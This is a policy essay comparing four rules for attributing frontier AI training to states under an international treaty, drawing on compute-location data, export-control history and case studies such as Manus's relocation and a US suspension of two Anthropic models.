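# Which states gain or lose under each rule for attributing AI development

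## What an attribution rule decides

Private companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, and their work often crosses borders. A developer with its headquarters in one country may rent computing capacity in another, on chips owned by a foreign investor, and then sell the finished model almost everywhere. Proposals for an international treaty on advanced AI mostly concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which take very large amounts of computation ("compute") to train. Such a treaty would bind states, but companies do most of the work it is meant to control. It would therefore need an attribution rule, a provision that determines which state is responsible for a given piece of AI development.

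General international law does not supply a rule for attributing AI development. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, set out in its articles on state responsibility that a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Everything a government's own organs do is attributable to the state, but a private company's conduct generally is not, unless the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The bar for control is high. When Nicaragua sued the United States over the US-backed contra rebels, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support but refused to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. By that reasoning, a laboratory that depends on government contracts and subsidised electricity probably remains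 a private actor.

In its commentary, which the United Nations has published together with later court decisions, the Commission accepts that a state could in theory be responsible for every person and company linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. It explains that international law avoids this to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A state can still be responsible for failing to prevent what private parties do, as when a government takes no steps to protect an embassy from a crowd. It can also give a "specific undertaking or guarantee" that goes beyond the general rules. An AI treaty would probably use both, with each party promising to prevent, limit or report certain training by private developers. These promises would mean little unless the treaty identified which developers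 each party's promise covered.

Drafters can easily leave this open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full treaty text with commentary, would forbid each party to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. The draft defines 20 terms, including the network speed at which separate chips count as one cluster, but it does not define jurisdiction. A company may fall within a state's jurisdiction because it operates there, because it has its registered home there, or because its product reaches people there.

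### Four possible rules

Under the **territorial rule**, a state is responsible for the training computation that runs within its borders. If a developer splits the training between two countries, each is responsible for the part that runs there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses this idea when it proposes national regimes to assure a government that companies are not conducting unsafe or secret frontier training "within its territory".

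The **company-nationality rule** holds a developer's home state responsible for all of a model's development, wherever the chips are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) takes a similar view of power over AI. It sorts jurisdictions by where frontier developers have their headquarters, and treats those without one as unable to regulate at the point of a model's creation. A state without a headquarters could reasonably dispute this if it hosts the data centre where the model is trained.

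Under the **chip-ownership rule**, the home state of the company that owns the chips is responsible for any model trained on them, even if the company only rents out computing capacity and plays no part in developing the model.

Under the **deployment-market rule**, the states where people buy or use a model are responsible for it, in proportion to use. Some domestic laws already apply similar tests to companies, though not to states. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws apply based on where users are located; one of them, SB 942, covers publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users, wherever the company is based.

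### Several valid claims to one activity

Each rule has some basis in the law of jurisdiction, which governs how far a state may extend its own laws. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law by American jurists, a state may regulate conduct, persons and things within its territory. It may also regulate its nationals at home and abroad, and conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect within its territory.

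The territorial rule rests on territory and the company-nationality rule on nationality. The deployment-market rule rests on effects and also on territory, since selling a service to someone in a country is partly an act within it. The chip-ownership rule is harder to justify, because nationality gives the owner's home state a claim over the owner, but not obviously over a foreign customer who rents the chips. Subsidiaries add a further complication, since a data-centre company registered in Abu Dhabi with an American parent could count as Emirati or as American. Ryngaert recounts a similar dispute in *International jurisdiction law*, in which the United States applies its sanctions to foreign firms that Americans control and has not given way to other governments' protests.

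These bases have no formal ranking, so several states can hold valid claims to the same activity. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a data centre may face jurisdiction claims from the country where it stands, the country where its operator has its headquarters and the country whose users' data it stores. Such claims have long conflicted in competition law. Ryngaert describes exporting states that tolerated cartels because the profits came home, and importing states that prosecuted the same cartels because their consumers paid the higher prices. In AI, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) reports a dispute between the United States and the EU over whether the EU's Digital Services Act should apply to American providers of language models. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance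 through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggested that a planned British law on frontier AI cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, a claim to jurisdiction based almost entirely on effects.

Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, gives reasons to doubt that general law can pick the strongest claim. Under the 1987 edition of the Restatement, binding custom required a state to hold back where its claim would be unreasonable in light of other states' interests. The 2018 edition reduced this to a principle for interpreting American statutes. It also requires a "genuine connection" between the regulating state and what it regulates, but that test excludes only the weakest claims. A data centre, a headquarters and a large user base would all presumably pass. Ryngaert still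 sees a role for reasonableness through general principles such as non-intervention, but agrees that there is too little state practice to support a customary duty to weigh competing claims.

A state with a valid claim may also lack control. States may, within limits, legislate for conduct abroad, but they can generally enforce their laws only at home. Richardson and colleagues add that a government's actual control over a foreign data centre depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. A treaty could therefore hold a state responsible for a model it has no practical means of stopping.

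### Burden and authority

Jurisdiction as described so far permits a state to regulate, but attribution in a treaty can require it to. Ryngaert's survey gives an example of two treaties that treat the same link, nationality, differently. The UN Torture Convention obliges a state to establish jurisdiction over torture by its nationals abroad, while the UN Convention against Corruption, for the most part, only allows a state to do the same for corruption.

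Attributing AI development to a state can impose a *burden* on it, meaning duties to report, inspect or restrain the activity, or to count computation against a limit. It can also give the state *authority*, the recognised right to license, inspect or stop the activity. A government may well want the authority without the burden, and a treaty need not assign both together.

The superintelligence draft separates the duties that come with attribution from the power to approve a training run. Any party with a run above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute) in its jurisdiction must report the run before it starts, submit the training code and an estimate of the run's size, and give the treaty's technical body supervised access to the data. The run may begin only when inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the site,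 have approved it in writing, so either country can block it. Suppose the site is in Brazil and the treaty counts the run as Brazilian. Brazil then does the reporting and opens the facility, while the United States and China decide whether the run goes ahead. Attribution is therefore almost entirely a burden for any party other than those two. If the treaty instead let the responsible state license the run and required the developer's home state to do the reporting, Brazil would have good reason to seek the same attribution.

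We can't say whether a state gains or loses under a given rule until the treaty specifies whether attribution brings burdens, authority or some mixture of the two. Negotiators could also use two rules, for instance by giving the state where the chips are the power to inspect and counting the compute against the developer's home state.

### The allocation formula

Burden, at least, lends itself to arithmetic. Let C(m) be the size of model m, and let a(m, s) be the share of that model which the attribution rule assigns to state s. The state's obligation is then

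O(s) = Σₘ C(m) × a(m, s), where Σₛ a(m, s) = 1 for every model m.

A state's obligation is the sum of the sizes of all models, each multiplied by the state's share of that model. For example, a state responsible for all of a 10²⁶ FLOP model and a quarter of a 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP model has an obligation of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since the shares of each model add to one, the obligations of all states add up to the combined size of all the models, Σₘ C(m). As long as the formula holds, changing the attribution rule therefore moves obligations between states without changing their total.

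Training compute is the natural measure of size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent treaty proposals and found that most set their duties by a threshold of training compute, with suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is easier to quantify than the alternatives and tends to rise with a model's capabilities. But it is an imperfect proxy for danger, and experts disagree about whether to include the compute that developers use to improve a model after its main training, or to run it. Choosing another measure would change only C(m) in the formula.

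The treaty has to apply its reporting threshold to a whole run before dividing the run between states. Suppose a developer does 60% of a 1.5 × 10²² FLOP run in one country and 40% in another. The run is above the draft's threshold, but the two parts, 0.9 and 0.6 × 10²² FLOP, are each below it. If every state compares only its own share with the threshold, nobody reports a run that the treaty was plainly meant to cover.

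The formula does not work where states share responsibility. Under the Commission's articles, a state that knowingly helps another to commit a wrongful act is itself responsible, and its responsibility does not reduce the other's. The phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction" in the superintelligence draft could have a similar effect. If the developer's home state and the state with the data centre both have jurisdiction over a forbidden run, both must stop it, and both are in breach if neither does. The shares then add up to two. This is arguably an advantage for a ban, because two governments that must each prevent the whole run give more protection than two that must each prevent half of it. Under a national compute limit, however, the same overlap counts the model twice. Authority fits the formula badly for a related reason, which is that a state with a forty per cent share of the right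 to stop a training run can either stop the whole run or not stop it at all.

Shares can also add up to less than one. A state outside the treaty has no obligations under it, so whatever share the rule assigns to that state drops out of the total. The deployment-market rule also can't assign shares before a model is released, because the model has no customers yet. A treaty that requires a report before training starts would therefore have no market shares to go by.

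### One invented model under all four rules

In an example with invented figures, a developer in California trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, doing 60% of the training in Texas and 40% in Abu Dhabi. An American cloud company owns all the chips used in Texas and half of those used in Abu Dhabi, and an Emirati firm owns the other half. After release, 30% of use is in the United States, 20% in the EU, 15% in India, 1% in the United Arab Emirates and 34% elsewhere. The table treats the EU as a single party.

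| Share of the invented model (%) | United States | UAE | EU | India | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial rule | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company-nationality rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip-ownership rule | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment-market rule | 30 | 1 | 20 | 15 | 34 |

Each row adds to 100, as the formula requires. For the same model and chips, the Emirati obligation ranges from zero under the company-nationality rule to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the territorial rule. If a share carries only burden, the Emirates do best where their share is zero, and the United States does best under the deployment-market rule. If it carries only authority, both countries' rankings of the rules reverse, so the Emirates do best at 40% and the United States under the company-nationality rule. India and the EU have a share under only one rule. Under the other three, they owe nothing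 for the model and, if authority follows attribution, have no say over it.

Different decisions also change different rows. If the developer moved its legal home to another country, the company-nationality rule would attribute the whole model to that country, and the other three rows would not change. Moving the Abu Dhabi part of the training to the American company's chips in Texas would bring the United States to 100% under both the territorial and the chip-ownership rules.

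Which states join the treaty matters as much as which rule it uses. If every state except the Emirates joins, the parties are responsible for 60% of the model under the territorial rule, 80% under the chip-ownership rule, 99% under the deployment-market rule and all of it under the company-nationality rule. If only the United States stays out, no party is responsible for the model under the company-nationality rule. Under the deployment-market rule, the parties are still responsible for 70% of it, but almost all of that share falls to states that had no part in its training.

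## The territorial rule: the state where the model is trained

The main argument for the territorial rule is that it places responsibility on the government best able to act. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips working together in data centres that draw megawatts of power. These data centres are hard to hide and can't move. The state where they stand can send in inspectors, and can cut the electricity if a developer refuses to stop a training run. Any other state would need the host state's permission or help.

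Territory is also the least contested basis of jurisdiction, since governments rarely deny that a state may regulate what happens on its own soil. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in their 2024 conference paper *Compute North vs. Compute South*, call it the most enforceable form of jurisdiction and note that small states have it as well as large ones. Control over data centres could therefore help states that have no other way to influence AI. The United States has jurisdiction over leading developers and the EU over a market they want to sell in, but a smaller state may have jurisdiction only over the data centres it hosts.

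Several proposals for governing AI through compute rely on this physical access. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argued that regulators can observe and measure compute more easily than data or algorithms, and can restrict it through the hardware. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also describe a proposal by Heim and colleagues (2024) for regulators to impose legal checks when a developer's code and data arrive at a data centre. The checks could support government records and common security standards, or block systems that don't comply. Norway already requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. The superintelligence draft described above goes further by placing foreign inspectors at the site, which requires the host's cooperation.

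Hosting a data centre does not guarantee control over it, though. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate activities on a country's territory from those of companies headquartered there. Vietnam, for example, hosts four of the positions they identify in the AI supply chain, but its own firms account for only one. They conclude that neither location nor headquarters alone establishes government control. A host state may also know little about what a data centre contains. Cloud companies treat the number of chips at each site as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed gave them a figure.

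### Where the chips are

No public register shows where developers train frontier models, so the best available guide is the location of AI chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of data pages from the research group Epoch AI, includes an explorer of chip imports, released in October 2026. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and roughly 18% in all other countries. If training were distributed in the same way as the chips, the territorial rule would attribute nearly three quarters of it to the United States.

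Epoch derives these shares from customs records and adds data on domestic production to capture chips that never cross a border, including those that China makes for itself. However, customs records miss smuggling. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI separately estimated that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. These fractions imply that China had about 9% of the world's compute, close to the figure from the imports explorer. At the top of the range, most of China's compute would be smuggled.

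Trade statistics also have more ordinary faults. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import around 15% of the world's production of chips of all kinds, yet official figures give it only 3% of world chip imports, presumably because many chips arrive inside finished goods. United Nations data also treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so chips moving between them count as exports. This matters for AI chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report of about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland. Customs records can show that such chips arrived, but not whether they are in use.

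Other methods give a similar share for the United States and a less certain one for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of individual AI supercomputers and found about 75% of it in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data on such systems, warned that the Chinese figures are a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

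A state's share also depends on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China at about 11% of world capacity by electrical power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computation per unit of power. A treaty that counts FLOP would need a measure like H100-equivalents. The 5% figure is half of Epoch's import-based estimate, perhaps because it comes from data on who owns chips rather than where they go.

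### Running and announced capacity in Europe and the Gulf

Europe 2031 estimates Europe's share of world compute at roughly 5%, down from 6 to 7% in early 2025. It projects about 2 GW of AI data centres in Europe by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, but Europe's share would still be only slightly above 5% because the rest of the world is also building quickly. These figures include Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's share is somewhat smaller. Most of the present capacity is in the Nordic countries, but France would lead by 2031, with 37% of the European total.

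In the Gulf, announced capacity is much larger than running capacity. According to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are together planning 8 to 10 GW. A single planned campus in Abu Dhabi accounts for 5 GW of that. If all the capacity planned by the three countries were running by 2031, they would have 2 to 3% of the 370 GW that *Europe 2031* forecasts for the world.

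The first large part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for the American developer OpenAI. The Emirati company G42 probably owns the chips, but the territorial rule ignores ownership. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the running capacity as zero. Epoch expected the first 200 MW, equivalent to about 253,000 H100s, in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. These figures are partly guesswork because Epoch's latest satellite image was a year old, even though the site is one of the most closely watched in the world.

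The first 200 MW would be less than 1% of the roughly 30 GW the world had at the start of 2026. The Emirates have other data centres, between 35 and 58 by the industry counts that DW cites, but those counts don't show how many contain AI chips. Near-term additions in Saudi Arabia also look small. The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that Amazon will make up to 50 MW available in the country's first AI zone by 2028.

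Some rankings nevertheless place the Emirates second in the world, behind only the United States. A ranking can produce this result if it counts announced capacity and leaves out China. The Federal Reserve did both in a chart of planned AI clusters through 2030, omitting China because it had too little information on projects there. Even by announced capacity, the Emirates' second place is not secure. Europe 2031 lists 5 GW of very large projects in India, the same as in the Emirates, and its forecast for France comes to nearly 8 GW in 2031. Under a treaty that attributes training as it happens, announced capacity is irrelevant until someone builds it.

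### Hosts of training and hosts of use

The type of chip matters as well as the number. Training works best on large clusters of the newest chips, while older chips are often good enough for inference (running a finished model for its users). Lehdonvirta and colleagues used this difference to divide the world into three groups. In October 2023 they listed every cloud region (a cluster of data centres where customers can rent computing) belonging to six large American and Chinese providers, then recorded which types of Nvidia chip each region offered.

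Of these providers' 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips. The paper calls the countries with chips suited to training, the H100 or the older A100, the "Compute North". This group includes the United States, China and 15 others, of which only India is outside the rich "Global North". Thirteen countries, the "Compute South", had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to inference. The remaining countries, the "Compute Desert", had no AI chips in any of these providers' regions.

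Under the territorial rule, a country's authority depends fairly directly on which group it is in. A country in the first group could require an audit before training begins, and so influence models that are later used worldwide. A country in the second could decide which models run in its territory but could do little about how developers make them. A country in the third could do neither through compute, although the authors note that rich countries in this group might build their own capacity or use diplomatic influence.

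The census is three years old. In 2023 the H100 was the most powerful chip available, and only nine of the cloud regions offered it, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. None of the three cloud regions in the Emirates had AI chips, which put the future site of Stargate UAE in the Compute Desert. Qatar was also in the Compute Desert, and Saudi Arabia was in the Compute South.

Even at the time, the method left out Google's own AI chips and all private clusters, and it counted every region equally, regardless of how many chips it had. China therefore ranked above the United States, with 27 regions offering AI chips against 22, whereas the United States has about seven times as much compute according to Epoch's import data. The three categories remain useful, but a treaty could not rely on the 2023 list of countries.

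### Chips are a poor guide to training

All these figures describe where chips are located, but the territorial rule depends on where training runs take place. Much of the world's compute runs existing models, and some of it supports research that never produces a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers use for research, training and inference, but it covers developers rather than host countries. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training compute, but it assigns each model to the countries associated with it, so a model from an American company counts as American even if the training ran in Abu Dhabi.

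Training is probably more concentrated in the United States than chips are. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that cloud companies prefer to put training capacity in a few very large sites, since most developers can send their work there without losing much performance. Inference benefits more from being close to users, because distance causes delays. Chips in importing states are therefore more likely to run models than to train them. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that Saudi officials were emphasising applications over training new models even before the Iran war. A state with 5% of the world's chips could easily have no frontier training, and therefore no obligation under this rule.

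Chinese developers may be able to do more training than the chips in China alone would allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, including what its companies rent remotely. The territorial rule would attribute any training on rented foreign chips to the state that hosts them, which benefits China if attribution brings only burdens.

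### Moving training to a lenient host

The main objection to the territorial rule is that developers can avoid it by training somewhere else. If strict rules apply in Texas, a company could move its next training run to a country with weak rules, or to one outside the treaty. Chinese companies have reportedly done something similar to get around American limits on chip exports. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) collects reports of firms that took their data to computers in other countries, without having to build anything there.

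How easily a developer can move depends on the size of the training run. Epoch's figures for Stargate UAE imply that one H100-equivalent performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in low-precision 8-bit arithmetic. Assuming a training run achieves 30% of that rate, one chip completes about 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. The table shows what a 90-day run would need, based on the ratio of power to compute in the site's first phase.

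| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2 | 2 kW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,100 | 1.7 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 21,000 | 17 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 210,000 | 170 MW |

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size of the invented model in the previous section, would take up most of the first phase of Stargate UAE, and few countries have a site like that. But a run of 10²² FLOP, the reporting threshold in the superintelligence draft, needs only two chips, which would fit in an office. Even at 10²⁵ FLOP, the highest threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found in their review, a developer could use a small data centre almost anywhere. The argument that training sites are large and conspicuous therefore holds for frontier models, but not at most of the thresholds in recent treaty proposals.

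For the largest runs, defenders of the rule can reply that new sites take time to build. Builders began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, so the first 200 MW will have taken about 18 months if it opens in December 2026, and the full gigawatt about two and a half years. Delays are common. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported an earlier target that the project has missed, and Epoch AI notes that a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late. Demand for compute will keep growing while a new host builds. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly fourfold in the time it takes to build the first phase.

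Electricity also limits the choice of host. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the Abu Dhabi campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the leading system in 2030 will need $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power, nearly twice the campus's planned capacity.

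Chips may be harder to obtain than power. The think tank IFP reports that demand for the main inputs to AI chips far exceeds supply in 2026, and that some customers are offering double the regular price. Reported export agreements suggest that G42 and the American company Oracle can acquire about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for Stargate UAE. The United States sets this limit independently of the host's own rules, and it would slow a move to a lenient host only while the United States was willing to restrict exports there. According to BTW Media's *US closes offshore AI chip loophole*, US export guidance is now based on who ultimately controls a buyer as well as where the chips are going.

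These obstacles slow the building of new capacity, but they don't prevent a developer from renting existing capacity. Most of the world's compute is in the United States, so a treaty that included the United States would leave relatively few places to move a frontier run. Moving will get easier as other countries complete sites of several hundred megawatts. A developer could then move a run by signing a contract and transferring its data, which is far quicker than building. How well the territorial rule worked would then depend on whether the host countries had joined the treaty and were willing to enforce it.

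The Iran war has also made hosts less willing to build large, visible sites. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a month later Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed its location on a map. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the government now plans to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. If it goes ahead, the Emirates could still inspect the sites and cut their power, but other governments would find it much harder to check from outside what the country was hosting.

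## The company-nationality rule: the developer's home state

The company-nationality rule places responsibility on the home state of the developer's management. A developer can train in several countries, but it normally has one management that decides what to train. The developer also employs the researchers and holds the weights, the numerical values that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A government with power over the company can therefore order it to stop a training run or withdraw a finished model, wherever the servers are.

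The way American developers obtain their chips strengthens this argument. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic has also agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from a rival developer, xAI, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic decides how to use those chips, although xAI owns them. A developer's suppliers and sites may change with every contract, but its home state usually stays the same.

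The rule also deals with the offshore training that weakens the territorial rule. Chinese firms that train abroad, for example, would remain China's responsibility.

### Tests of a company's home state

A treaty would need a test for deciding which state is a company's home. Incorporation is the simplest, since it depends only on where the company is registered. A headquarters test depends on where its senior managers work. An ultimate-parent test gives every subsidiary the nationality of the company at the top of its ownership chain. Effective control is the loosest of the four and depends on who can direct the company's decisions in practice. The choice of test makes no difference for most frontier developers. For example, OpenAI is American under all four.

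Google DeepMind is the largest exception. It began as an independent company in London, which Google bought in 2014 and merged with an American research group in 2023. Its headquarters are still in London, so it is British if the treaty applies the rule to the laboratory itself. Under an ultimate-parent test it is American, because Google's parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware company with its head office in California. Incorporation gives no clear answer, since the group includes both British and American companies.

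Manus is harder to place because it has moved. It makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. A treaty on frontier models might not cover it, but its moves are well documented. A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing on the legal site Chambers, traces the product to engineers at a Beijing company founded in April 2022. A Singapore company followed around 2023 and became the official developer. Manus released its agent in March 2025, moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore that summer, and announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. The press estimated the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

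On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it. Its one-sentence order named the Manus "project" rather than the Singapore company. The order gave no reasons, but the Chambers analysis suggests that this wording let officials treat the research in Beijing, the move and the sale as one continuous matter. If so, China's claim depended heavily on where the work began, which is a fifth possible test.

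| Test | Google DeepMind | Manus, autumn 2025 | Manus, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | UK and US | Singapore | Singapore |
| Headquarters | UK | Singapore | Singapore |
| Ultimate parent | US | Unclear, possibly Cayman Islands | US |
| Effective control | US | Unclear | US |
| Where the work began | UK | China | China |

Britain could claim much of Google DeepMind by the reasoning that made Manus Chinese. The table also shows why the parties to a treaty would have to share one test. If China went by origin and the United States by ultimate parent, both would have claimed Manus in January 2026, and its shares would have added up to two. But if a developer is registered in a country that uses the headquarters test and headquartered in one that uses incorporation, neither country is responsible.

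A treaty would need to set the date on which a developer's nationality is determined, as well as the test for determining it. Manus could count as Chinese in early 2025, Singaporean that autumn and American by the new year, though its product stayed much the same. Fixing a model's nationality when its training starts would prevent a later sale from shifting past obligations. But it would also leave the old home state responsible for a model whose weights now belong to a foreign company, so duties that continue after training would probably have to pass to the buyer's state.

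### How training divides between countries

Under this rule, the United States and China would be responsible for almost all frontier training, judging by Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which draws on Epoch's database of models. Other countries hold about 18% of the world's AI compute, so most host states would go from a modest share to almost nothing.

Poleg can include only models whose training compute someone has estimated, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. The missing models are probably mostly American, because the leading American developers keep their weights private while many Chinese developers publish theirs. Poleg also divides a model equally among countries when its developers come from more than one. A treaty could copy this method for joint projects, though it doesn't account for who did most of the work.

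Epoch AI's estimates of chip use, published in September 2026, show the size of the largest American developers. The estimates cover all the compute each company used at the end of 2025, whether or not it owned the chips.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
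| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch does not know how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI and other work, such as recommending content to users. OpenAI's figure is better supported because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, probably less than half of the AI compute running worldwide at the time.

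Much of this compute was not for training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A treaty that counted only final runs would therefore cover a small part of these totals, and the companies' ranking might change.

Even so, much could depend on the nationality test. Google DeepMind accounts for about 26% of the five developers' compute (18% to 36% across Epoch's range). A treaty that determined nationality by the laboratory's headquarters would attribute all of that compute to Britain instead of the United States. Epoch's smuggling estimates imply that all the AI chips in China totaled roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, so Britain's obligation under the headquarters test could approach China's.

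### Export rules based on headquarters

US export policy is good evidence that officials can write such tests into law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS (2025), issued the AI diffusion rule, which required licences to export advanced chips, and the weights of the most powerful closed models, to most of the world. A company located in a listed country could receive them without a licence, but only if it and its ultimate parent were also headquartered in listed countries, so a Chinese group could not qualify by opening a subsidiary in one. The law firm Perkins Coie explained that officials would start from a presumption of denial for weights if a company or its parent was headquartered outside the list.

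The agency applied the same test to rented compute. Buyers using the exemption had to certify that they would not, without permission, rent the chips to companies from outside the listed countries to train models above a compute threshold. Cloud companies would have had to find out where each such customer's ultimate parent had its headquarters, and a treaty would require much the same information.

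No one knows how well this would have worked, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before the end of the 120 days BIS had given exporters to comply with most of it. The administration's later policy has been more piecemeal, with agreements on chip sales to particular countries, such as the Emirates, and separate guidance for exporters. The idea behind the headquarters test survived, because the guidance that BTW Media describes depends partly on who ultimately controls a buyer.

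Besides relying on nationality, the diffusion rule covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad using chips subject to American controls. A treaty that attributed each model only to its developer's home state would confirm American authority over American developers, but the United States would presumably have to give up its claim over those foreign-trained weights, and with it one means of controlling foreign developers.

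### The suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government used its power over a developer directly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* explains that Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were unavailable by the morning after the order arrived.

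Anthropic obeyed even though it thought the order was wrong. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

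Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed among other things to look for and address security risks. Fried adds that the company reportedly agreed to give the government access to future frontier models before their public release. Within days of the order, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

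In Europe the suspension raised alarm about dependence on American companies. A French government advisory council called it "the materialization of the kill switch", in Fried's translation. European customers had lost a service because of a decision their own governments had no part in. A treaty that gave authority to the developer's home state would legally recognise this power to cut off foreign customers. The EU would have good reason to resist unless the treaty also required the home state to consult affected countries.

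The episode is weaker evidence about training because the order concerned the use of finished models. Much of Anthropic's compute is also in the United States, including about 500,000 H100-equivalents at an Amazon site in Indiana at the end of 2025, so the territorial rule would have supported a similar order. A harder case would be a training run in a foreign data centre when the host government wanted the run to continue. The developer could tell its staff to stop work, but the host government might seize the weights stored there, and the home state could do little to prevent it.

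A home state may also choose not to act against a developer whose success it regards as a national advantage, just as the exporting states tolerated cartels. The rule would attribute nearly all frontier training to the United States and China. Each would then depend on its main rival to restrain that rival's companies, and other countries would depend on both.

### Moving the company instead of the data centre

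If attribution brings heavy burdens, developers may try to change their nationality. Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff within months, much faster than anyone could build a large data centre. It had only 105 employees at the end of 2025, and a developer with thousands would find the move much harder. A company of any size can change its place of registration more easily than it can move its headquarters and staff, so a treaty based on incorporation alone would invite evasion.

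An ultimate-parent test would prevent a developer from changing its nationality in the simplest way, by moving its research into a foreign subsidiary. An American developer's Singapore subsidiary would still count as American. Some international tax rules are based on the parent company for a similar reason. But the test fails if the whole group acquires a new parent abroad, and Manus may already have had a holding company in the Cayman Islands. A control test would cover that case too, as long as the same people still ran the business.

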